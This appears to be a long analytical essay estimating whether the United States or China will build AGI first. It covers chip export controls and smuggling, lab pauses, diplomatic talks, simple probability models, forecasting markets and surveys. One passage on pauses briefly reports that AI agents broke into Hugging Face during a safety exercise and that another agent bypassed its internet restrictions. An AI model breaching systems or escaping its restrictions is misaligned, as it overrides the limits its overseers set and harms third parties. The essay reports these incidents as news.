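Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The researchers used two methods. They added up chips that had allegedly gone missing on the way to other countries and assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of such cases, which gave 530,000. They also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell, which gave 700,000.

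The detection rate is largely a guess, so the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, China would have had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

Chinese companies that couldn't legally import advanced chips found it easier to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, which seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of AI chips as a result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs the export controls, now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

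The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. With that many chips, a company could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek V3 in about four months, but the largest run of 2025 would take over fifty years. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American companies' own data centres there.

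The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's success will depend on whether data centres can find out who ultimately owns their customers.

### Do the controls slow China?

Chinese companies' behaviour is the best evidence that these resources decide the order. People still buy smuggled chips, which can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. Companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble if Huawei's chips were good enough. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo rather than money, and Tencent's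 president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

The effect is less clear in the model gap, which didn't grow steadily as the controls tightened. Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips may have delayed it, or better methods and distillation may have hidden it. Nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited chips, and they might have been level or ahead.

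Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave Washington with no control. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes this as one reason the administration allowed H200 sales. The controls have created a protected market for Huawei, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

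But besides demand, Huawei needs memory and advanced chipmaking machines, which the controls withhold. Software is another obstacle, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented. Beijing had been funding chip independence since well before 2022, and it restricted Nvidia imports even when Washington allowed them. The critics could therefore be right about the 2030s while the controls still reduce China's chances of building AGI first if AGI arrives sooner.

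### Pauses and calls to slow down

The leader can also give up some of its lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported.

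These pauses covered only particular kinds of work at particular companies, and other companies kept going. Their effect was therefore much smaller than that of a halt to all American progress, which would reduce the lead by a month for every month that China carried on. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index still grew that autumn, though partly because the index changed. No published estimate isolates the pauses' effect on the lead.

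A longer, coordinated slowdown could matter more. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If every American laboratory worked at half speed for a year and Chinese ones didn't slow down, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. The lead would shrink less if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models.

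### The US–China dialogue

An agreement with Beijing could make it safer for American companies to slow down. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and China's text uses the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

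Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announced commitments limits training or compute, so they do not directly affect who is ahead.

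VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The chip rule has added to the strain. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures days before the Shenzhen meeting. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that Beijing's suspension of its export ban on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, was due to expire at the end of the month.

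## How is a lead turned into a probability?

The United States could be seven months ahead and still come second, so to turn a lead into a probability, a forecaster must also estimate how much the order could change before anyone builds AGI. Two simple models handle this differently. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, except for the measured lead of about seven months. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that a witness also gave this figure to Congress.

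### A constant chance each year

Suppose country A has a 20% chance of building AGI in any year and country B has a 5% chance, for as long as neither has succeeded. A is then four times as likely as B to be the one that succeeds:

P(A first) = a ÷ (a + b) = 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 80%.

If both succeeding in the same year counts as a tie, the exact figures are 79% for A, 17% for B and 4% for a tie. Adding a third country with a 1% chance each year lowers A's probability to 20 ÷ 26, or 77%.

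The arrival date has no effect on A's chance of being first. If both chances were half as large, AGI would take about twice as long on average, but A would still be first about 80% of the time. This helps a forecaster who has no idea when AGI will arrive, but it is also the model's main fault. If ten years went by without AGI, A's probability under the model would still be about 80%, however much B had learned.

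*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) calls economic models of races between companies "memoryless" if past research has no effect on the chance of success today. In Doraszelski's own model, that chance depends on both current research and accumulated knowledge.

Accumulated knowledge also affects how hard each side tries. In several older models, a company that falls behind invests less and so falls further behind. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can decide a race if the follower has no way to leapfrog the leader. But Doraszelski found that the follower eventually works harder than the leader. His example is Celera Genomics, which started as the underdog against the public Human Genome Project in 1998 and had a draft of the human genome by 2000. He counts this as a win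 for Celera, though the two announced their drafts together at the White House.

The contest between American and Chinese AI companies fits neither pattern neatly. The American companies are ahead and spend far more, as the older models would predict. But the Chinese companies haven't given up, probably because a good second-best AI model still earns money.

### A lead and a spread

The other model starts from the lead. Let D be the number of months between A's arrival at AGI and B's, so that D is negative if B gets there first. The best guess for D is today's lead, L, but luck could make it larger or smaller. The model assumes that D follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean L and standard deviation s. This means that D will be within s months of L about two-thirds of the time. The chance that the leader is first is then

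P(D > 0) = Φ(L ÷ s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. With a lead of seven months, the results are:

| Years until AGI | s (months) | L ÷ s | Chance that the leader is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.17 | 88% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.58 | 72% |
| 16 | 24 | 0.29 | 61% |

The years in the table are calculated on the assumption that s grows with the square root of time. If luck in one year is independent of luck in the next, good and bad years partly cancel out, so the spread after four years is only twice the spread after one. Six months is a reasonable guess for s in the first year, given that the measured gap ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025.

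Much of the uncertainty about AGI's date affects both countries, so using it as s would be a mistake. If AGI is harder to build than people think, it will be harder for everyone. Suppose each country's date is uncertain by 24 months. If the two dates were independent, s would be 34 months and the leader would have only a 58% chance of being first. With a correlation of 0.9, s would be 11 months and the chance 74%.

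Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the forecaster has to average over the possible dates. Giving the one-year case a weight of 40%, the four-year case 40% and the sixteen-year case 20% produces

0.4 × 88% + 0.4 × 72% + 0.2 × 61% ≈ 76%.

This still assumes that one of the two countries will be first. Allowing 3% for all other countries leaves about 74% for the United States and 23% for China. The allowance would have to be much larger if the rules counted Google DeepMind as British.

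There is some evidence that spreads grow in roughly this way. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the cost records of 53 technologies, pretended to be at some date in the past, and forecast what came next. The squared error grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ² ÷ m,

where τ is how many years ahead they were forecasting and m is how many past yearly changes they used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated luck and gives the square-root rule. The second comes from getting the trend itself wrong, and over long periods it takes over. With m at 5 and s still six months after one year, s would be about 15 months after four years and 45 after sixteen. The leader's chances in those cases would fall to 68% and 56%, but the weighted average would drop only from 76% to 74%.

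Farmer and Lafond also used a formula of the same form as Φ(L ÷ s) to estimate the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a rival technology. But they studied the costs of products such as transistors and polystyrene, so applying their results to AGI is only an analogy.

### Hazell's 70%

The second model helps explain a forecast by Julian Hazell. In February 2023, he wrote in *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* that the United States was "much more likely" than China to create transformative AI first, "especially under short(ish) timelines (next 5-15 years)". He put 70% next to this claim, a figure that is easy to misreport as the chance he gave the United States of being first.

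A reader posting as MichaelA objected that the figure mixed two claims. One was that the United States was much more likely to be first, and the other was that this was especially so if AI came soon. It was unclear whether the 70% applied to the first claim, to both together, or to the first on the assumption that AI would come soon. Even on the simplest reading, 70% was Hazell's confidence that the chance was high, and he hadn't said how high. Suppose "much more likely" means 90%, and that if Hazell was wrong the chance was 55%. His overall forecast would then be

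0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 55% ≈ 80%.

MichaelA asked instead for the probability that the United States would be first, both overall and if AI arrived within 5 to 15 years. Hazell accepted the point and explained that he had written his conclusions first and added the percentages afterwards.

The word "especially" makes sense, though, because the same lead counts for less if AI arrives later. Hazell thought the runner-up might be only a year or two behind. With a lead of 18 months and the same growth in s as before, the leader's chance is 91% if AI arrives in five years and 78% if it arrives in fifteen. A later arrival would also give China more time to deal with its weaknesses. Hazell considered hardware one of its biggest problems in the short to medium term, and said he would rate its prospects higher if it solved its semiconductor problems. If the lead had shrunk to six months by the fifteenth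 year, the leader's chance would be only 60%.

### What could upset the calculation

A bell curve suits a race decided by many small pieces of luck, but a single new method could reset the order. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a method, and that it would leave the two countries level. The leader's 76% then becomes

0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 71%.

An even split probably overstates China's chances, because China has fewer chips to exploit a public method with. Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI, doubted that such resets happen much. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on a book by Nick Bostrom, that in nine years of research Hanson never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. But he left the field long before the switch to deep learning, which did make a huge difference.

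Theft and publication reduce the lead without reversing it. A country can't steal an AGI that nobody has built, but it can steal earlier work and get close enough to finish first with a little luck. If theft cut a seven-month lead to two months with a year to go, the leader's chance of building AGI first would fall from 88% to 63%. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that people often credit spying with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. He thinks spying will continue to work well and that rivals would get key ideas about AI within two months to two years. If anything, AI looks easier to steal than the bomb, because the Soviets still needed reactors and factories after they had the plans, while a thief who copies a model's parameters needs only chips to run it.

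A war over Taiwan would hurt both countries. If it delayed AGI by two years in each, from four years away to six, the lead in months would stay the same, but the trailing country would have more time to overtake the leader. The leader's chance of being first would fall from 72% to 68%. Epoch AI considers China more exposed to a semiconductor shock, however, so the lead might grow.

Delay could also bring rivals closer together. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. If a delay shrank L and s in the same proportion, the odds would not change. But if only weeks separated the two countries, which one counted as first could easily depend on whether the training, announcement or release date was used.

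If the leader alone deliberately slows down, L shrinks. Losing one month lowers the leader's chance from 88% to 84% in the one-year case and from 72% to 69% in the four-year case. Working at half speed for a year would lose six months and lower the chance in the one-year case to 57%. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". That claim is reasonable for tests that take a few weeks, and a safety rule that also kept spies out could even protect the lead. The claim would be much harder to defend for a long pause that only one country observed.

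### If AI speeds up AI research

The model also uses today's lead as the best guess for the lead at the finish, which would be wrong if being ahead helped a country get further ahead. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom argued that it could. If AI began to improve very quickly, a project that reached this stage slightly later might still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence.

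When AI speeds up AI research, the leader's gap in ability can grow while its gap in time stays the same. Suppose American AI reaches a level at which it doubles the speed of American research, and Chinese AI reaches the same level seven months later with the same effect. In those seven months the Americans do fourteen months' work at the old speed, so the gap in ability doubles. But China then follows the same path, still seven months behind. The American chance of being first still improves, because AGI arrives sooner and China has less time to overtake. If the speed-up brought AGI forward from four years away to one, that chance would rise from 72% to 88%.

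The delay itself grows if the follower gets a smaller boost. Suppose two years of research at the old speed remain when each country reaches that level. An American laboratory working at double speed needs 12 months. If a shortage of chips lets a Chinese laboratory work only one and a half times as fast, it needs 16 months, and because it started seven months late, it finishes 11 months behind. An unequal boost is quite likely, since automated researchers run on chips and also need them for experiments.

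Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the opposing view in a contribution to Grace's notes. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and that a small group with better tools will still do less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This argument is strong against one small company taking over the world, but weaker against the United States extending its lead over China, because the United States already has several times as much compute.

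The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By February, Cotra already thought her January forecasts for software engineering were too cautious. An American laboratory can also use a better model in its own research than any that Chinese developers can rent or copy, as OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model illustrates.

MiniMax's heavy use of AI to write code suggests that Chinese companies get a boost from AI too. The public gap was still only about eight months in April, which suggests that the lead is not growing rapidly. It seems fair to allow for modest growth. If the lead, L, grew from seven months to nine over four years, the leader's chance would rise from 72% to 77%.

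### Earlier races

Forecasters sometimes check such models against past races, above all the ones between the United States and the Soviet Union. Ord gives the dates for the weapons in this table. Each gap is the time until the other of the two countries did the same:

| Achievement | First | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 1 to 3 years |
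| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | about a year |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 1961 | 10 months |
| People on the Moon | United States, 1969 | the Soviet Union never did it |

A seven-month lead in AI looks ordinary next to the gaps in earlier technology races, which ran from months to a few years. Some leaders were also overtaken. The Soviet Union was ahead in early spaceflight but lost the race to the Moon. China tested a fission bomb four years after France but a fusion bomb a year before it. The definition of "first" also matters, because flying a missile and putting it into service are different milestones. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, two years before the American one entered service.

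The wartime race to build the atomic bomb shows the risk of relying on an early lead. By Ord's account, Germany had moderate political support for its programme in 1939 and Britain in 1940, while the American effort spent three years in a badly run committee. The British were ahead in theory and had to tell the Americans that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons. Once the United States committed itself, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. A forecaster in 1940 who looked only at who was ahead would have picked the wrong country. It would have been better to ask which country could afford the largest industrial project in history, which is a reason to use compute as well as test scores.

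Ord warns against using the atomic bomb as a guide to other technologies. Governments built it in wartime, while companies are building AI and selling it as they develop it. The other cases aren't independent, because the same two governments ran most of these races and the early satellites were launched on rockets developed from missiles. People also tend to remember close, dramatic races, which makes upsets look more common than they are.

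Even a clean set of cases would give only a rough estimate if it were this small. Suppose there had been six independent races just like the one for AGI, and the early leader had won four. Someone who started with no view about how often leaders win would then put the leader's chance at 63%, with a 95% range of 29% to 90%. That range is too wide to choose between the 61% and the 88% in the table of leads.

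## Who is expected to be first now?

Forecasting sites give American companies about an 80% or higher chance of building AGI first, which is more than a seven-month lead would justify by itself. The best-known estimate by a Chinese executive is in the same range. But when pollsters asked the public in 15 countries who was ahead in AI, people in most of them picked China.

### Which company

Metaculus opened its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* in August 2025 and plans to close it at the end of 2075. Manifold's question, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, closes at the end of 2029. To qualify on Manifold, an AI must match human professionals in at least 95% of the jobs people can do remotely.

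| | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 61 | 78 | 60 |
| Alphabet | 35.2% | 33.1% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 21.6% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 25.6% | 18.9% | 36% |

Anthropic gained the most on Metaculus, where its share rose by almost nine points in about half a year. In that time, its model Claude took first place in Arena's ratings. Manifold's traders preferred OpenAI, though one bet against it, arguing that Anthropic kept hiring OpenAI's staff. At around the same time, The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, who bet real money, put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI the next year at 11% to 15%, but those odds don't show how they rated its rivals.

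None of these crowds is large. About 1,900 people on Metaculus have forecast when AGI will arrive, but only 98 have forecast who will build it, according to a later copy of Metaculus' list. They also have little reason to be careful, because a bad guess may not lose them any points for decades. Manifold's traders risk only play money. Its market also favors whoever is ahead today, because its fallback rule rewards the most progress by 2030.

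### From companies to countries

All three companies in the table have American owners, so adding their shares on Metaculus gives a minimum for the United States:

- November 2025: 35.2 + 21.5 + 17.7 = 74.4%
- June 2026: 33.1 + 26.4 + 21.6 = 81.1%

The full American figure is probably higher, since some of the remainder should belong to other American companies. Manifold listed Meta separately at 6% and Elon Musk's companies at 10%, which brought its American total to 81%.

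The combined share of the three favourites on Metaculus rose by 6.7 points, but forecasters may not have become more confident in the United States. A forecaster who moved ten points from xAI to Anthropic would have raised that share without changing her mind about the country.

The same sum also limits China's chance to 18.9% in June 2026, and that figure covers European companies, governments and any other American companies as well as Chinese ones. If the laboratory's location counted instead of its owner's, most of Alphabet's 33.1% would go to Britain. The United States would then have at least 48%, and Britain would be the second favourite, well ahead of China.

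These totals are higher than the bell-curve model produces from the lead alone. With a seven-month lead, the leader's chance in the model reaches 81% only if AGI is less than two years away, and it is 72% if AGI is four years away. In copies of Metaculus from 2026, the median date for a general AI system ranges from November 2030 to December 2032. The forecasters may be right to go higher, because the model doesn't include the American advantage in chips.

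But the list of options may also have influenced Manifold's traders. It names no Chinese company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot fall under "another specific company", along with Mistral and every other start-up not on the list, and traders gave that whole group 10%. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people moved far too little of the probability to "all other problems".

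In December 2025, 25 traders on Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* gave the United States 39% and China 22%. These odds are much closer, but they are about economic growth, not about building AGI. The winner is the first country whose economy grows at an annualised rate above 30% for at least one quarter because of AI. That means growth of about 6.8% in three months, which is much easier for a small economy. Singapore was at 6%, ahead of Britain.

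A country could win this market with AI built in another country. It might not even need to use the AI much, because an AI company could raise its GDP by moving assets there on paper. Multinational companies did this in Ireland in 2015, and it was the main reason GDP grew by about a quarter that year. The market's creator decides whether the growth is clearly linked to AI. The market is therefore poor evidence about who will build AGI. Manifold's question about "China or the US" has only three traders and doesn't show which of the two they expect to be first, since it resolves YES for either.

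Individual forecasters have mostly leaned towards the United States too. In 2023 Hazell was 70% confident that the United States was much more likely than China to build AGI first, and an American company also leads in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

### Company, university or government

China would probably need a government project to win through state power, and forecasters don't expect a government project to build AGI first. In 2026, 97 people on Metaculus gave an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project. On another question, 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit corporation.

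The figures for other kinds of organisation are older. In about October 2024, 92 people put the chance that a university would develop the first AGI at 4%, in response to MaxR's question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. The figure for a non-profit was 10%. In December 2024, 69 people gave a nationalised organisation a 12% chance, in response to a Metaculus question that begins with the same words.

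The five figures add up to 124%, partly because the categories overlap. A government could nationalise a company or make it part of a state project. OpenAI was also hard to classify in 2024, when a non-profit controlled its for-profit business. In addition, the same people did not answer every question on the same day.

A different Metaculus crowd of 91 people expects somebody to launch an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, with a median date of February 2028. That is almost three years before the median date for AGI in the same copy. So the forecasters seem to think a state project is likely to begin in time but unlikely to be first. They may expect it to start too far behind, or expect private companies to do the work with government money. The 11% is also well below the 34% average from the IAPS workshop, but participants there assumed the United States would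 be first and counted government-led consortia.

### Foreign-policy specialists

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and got 362 responses. The main question, in CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, was "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a slider from "2-3 actors" to dozens.

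Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that 46% of the experts surveyed expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% put the slider near the middle. As *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests, the experts probably disagree about whether better models will keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford, or whether researchers will find methods cheap enough for many to use.

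Neither answer names a country. The actors could be companies in one country, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or two countries, such as the United States and China. A respondent who expected total American dominance could have moved the slider to the same end as one who expected an even contest with China.

Later in the survey, CFR asked a better question, which offered a choice of two kinds of US–China duopoly, American dominance, Chinese dominance, or a world with at least five actors near the frontier. Brandt and Segal don't cover the answers in their discussion of the results. Even those answers would describe the world in 2035, and a country that built AGI first in 2029 might have lost its lead by then.

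The respondents' expertise was mostly in international affairs. Of those who gave their field, 17% worked in AI or computer science research. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America. Among the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of the 95 who were 65 or older. The older group was the largest age group, so a younger sample would probably have reversed the overall result. CFR says that it was collecting experts' expectations and that the sample doesn't represent the wider population.

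The survey also covered events that might change the outcome. Of the respondents, 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, and more than 65% thought a major open-source release at the frontier would spread it more widely. Respondents saw a US–China agreement as the most likely source of any binding rules, but in June 2026, 110 people on Metaculus gave only a 5% chance to a US–China treaty limiting AGI by 2030.

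### Chinese insiders

Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on the Qwen models, said at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

Lin's estimate sets an upper limit on the chance that a Chinese company builds AGI first, because that company would have to pass all of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If AGI arrives by about 2031, his estimate implies a chance of less than 20%. The bell-curve model gives the trailing country a 28% chance when AGI is four years away, so Lin was more pessimistic about China than the measured gap implies.

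Executives at the summit blamed limited computing capacity and American export controls. They said American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's, so Chinese companies had to use what capacity they had on current projects. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has only about seven times as much capacity as China. The executives may have been comparing individual companies or exaggerating.

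Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. The Decoder commented that recent Chinese open-source releases suggested otherwise. Tang's claim is hard to check because outsiders don't know how far American laboratories' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones.

Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised over $1 billion between them on the Hong Kong stock market. New shareholders don't want to hear such a warning, which makes it more believable. But modesty can also be useful, because it supports requests to Beijing for more chips and subsidies and gives Washington less reason to tighten its controls.

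Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, which would be between 2029 and 2031, though he considered the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical obstacle. If he is right, and if Metaculus forecasters are right that AGI will take until 2030 or later, the two countries could have close to even odds of building it first. Yao and Lin may disagree less than they seem to, because catching up is easier than overtaking and Yao gave no probability.

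Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made this distinction in an interview with CNBC the same month. He said Chinese models might be only months behind, but Chinese companies had not yet shown that they could produce something new beyond the frontier. He competes with these companies, so he has a reason to play them down. But the distinction matters here, because the first AGI can't be copied from an existing one.

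State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a report from the investment firm Air Street Capital, makes a bolder-sounding prediction, that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. This is an easier target than AGI because there are several major leaderboards, new models rearrange them every few weeks, and a month in first place on any of them would be enough. If it happened, it would be good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could lead for a while, but it should only modestly raise the odds of China building AGI first unless the lead lasted.

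### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic's forecast for 2028 depends on whether Washington tightens export rules. If it does, the company thinks democracies could have a lead of one to two years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a similar choice in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek. If China could get millions of chips, he expected both it and the United States to have extremely capable AI. If it couldn't, he thought the United States and its allies might be the only ones with it, at least for a time.

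A longer lead would make the leader much more likely to be first. If AGI were two years away, the bell-curve model would put the leader's chance at 80% with a lead of seven months, 92% with 12 months and over 99% with 24 months.

Getting from seven months to 24 is the difficult part, because it requires that China can't replace the missing chips with Huawei's or smuggled ones, and that Chinese laboratories find it harder to learn from American models. Critics object that the controls push China into building its own chip industry, but that matters little if AGI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic thinks it could. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. Its argument may still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone without that interest reached the same conclusion.

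Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, used the Chinese threat to argue for the opposite policy. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and mentioned its cheap energy and the West's increasingly complex regulations. Within hours Nvidia released a milder statement in which he called China "nanoseconds behind" and said that America should win over developers worldwide. Both statements suited Nvidia's aim of selling its chips to Chinese developers.

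Ten months later Huang announced that AGI had arrived, in the form of an American model trained on Nvidia's chips. If he meant both claims, he can't have been talking about AGI when he said that China would win. He may have meant a contest over factories, customers and software developers, in which being first matters much less. This ambiguity is common because executives and politicians seldom say what the race is for.

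### What the public thinks

The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a June 2026 report. In 11 of the countries, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority said that China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Futurism reports that the exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. GZERO Media (2026) lists the 15 countries, and China is not among them.

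Americans gave nearly opposite answers to two pollsters at about the same time. In Public First's poll, 51% said the United States was leading and 24% said China was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 12% of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% said China was.

Pew let people answer that the two countries were equally advanced, and 18% did. Another 33% weren't sure. These options can't explain the reversal, because among people who chose one of the two countries, 68% chose the United States in Public First's poll and 25% did in Pew's. The wording or the samples must account for most of the difference. Many people probably don't have a firm opinion, since a change of pollster can turn a large American lead into a large Chinese one.

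Using AI doesn't seem to have much effect on whether people think China is ahead. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% of chatbot users thought China was more advanced, the same share as among non-users. Users were only somewhat more likely to choose the United States, by 16% to 9%. The Next Web suggests that headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models have influenced the public. It also reports that most people who said they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

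If people took "AI" to mean the most capable models, those who chose China were wrong, judging by the test results. But they may have been thinking of robots, cameras or automated factories, where China has a better claim to lead. Neither pollster asked who would build AGI, so the polls are evidence of China's reputation but very little evidence of its chances of being first.

### How one person could give all these answers

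Many of these answers are compatible. A person could believe that China leads in robots and in the industrial use of AI, that the best American models are seven months ahead, and that AGI is four years away. She might tell Public First that China is ahead, but on Metaculus she would put about 70% on American companies. If CFR asked her about 2035, she might move the slider towards diffusion because she expects many others to have caught up by then. In Manifold's market on economic growth, she might bet on Singapore.

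Her answers would also depend on when somebody asked her. The Metaculus percentages from June 2026 predate Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pauses and the November rule on renting chips abroad. The Beijing estimates are five months older. Some of these developments raise China's chances and others lower them, so it isn't clear which way an updated forecast would move.

The definition of AGI could move her forecast as much as any of that news. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that people will eventually agree that Astra was AGI. In that case the United States has already won, and her estimate for it rises from 72% to

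0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 72% = 79%.

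## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Unless GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, nobody can yet say which country was first, so forecasts of that can't be graded yet. But forecasters have also made many predictions on smaller questions about AI, and some of those can now be checked.

### Why one event can't rank forecasters

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

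Suppose one forecaster gives the United States a 90% chance of building AGI first and another gives it 70%. If the United States is first, they score 0.01 and 0.09. If it isn't, they score 0.81 and 0.49. Either way one of them looks much better, but if the true chance was 80%, both were ten points out and neither deserved to win. Their expected scores are the same:

- for 70%: 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17
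- for 90%: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17

A forecaster who said exactly 80% would expect 0.16, which is hardly any better. Compared with the person who said 70%, she gains 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it doesn't, so on one question luck swamps her advantage of 0.01. The standard deviation of that luck is 0.08. For her average advantage to be twice as large as the luck in it, she would need

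(2 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01)² = 256

independent questions of this kind. There will be only one first AGI.

Scoring forecasters on many smaller questions that resolve sooner makes it possible to judge them before anyone builds AGI. But those questions have to be relevant to which country will build it first, and the ones that resolve fastest often aren't.

### A Chinese frontier laboratory

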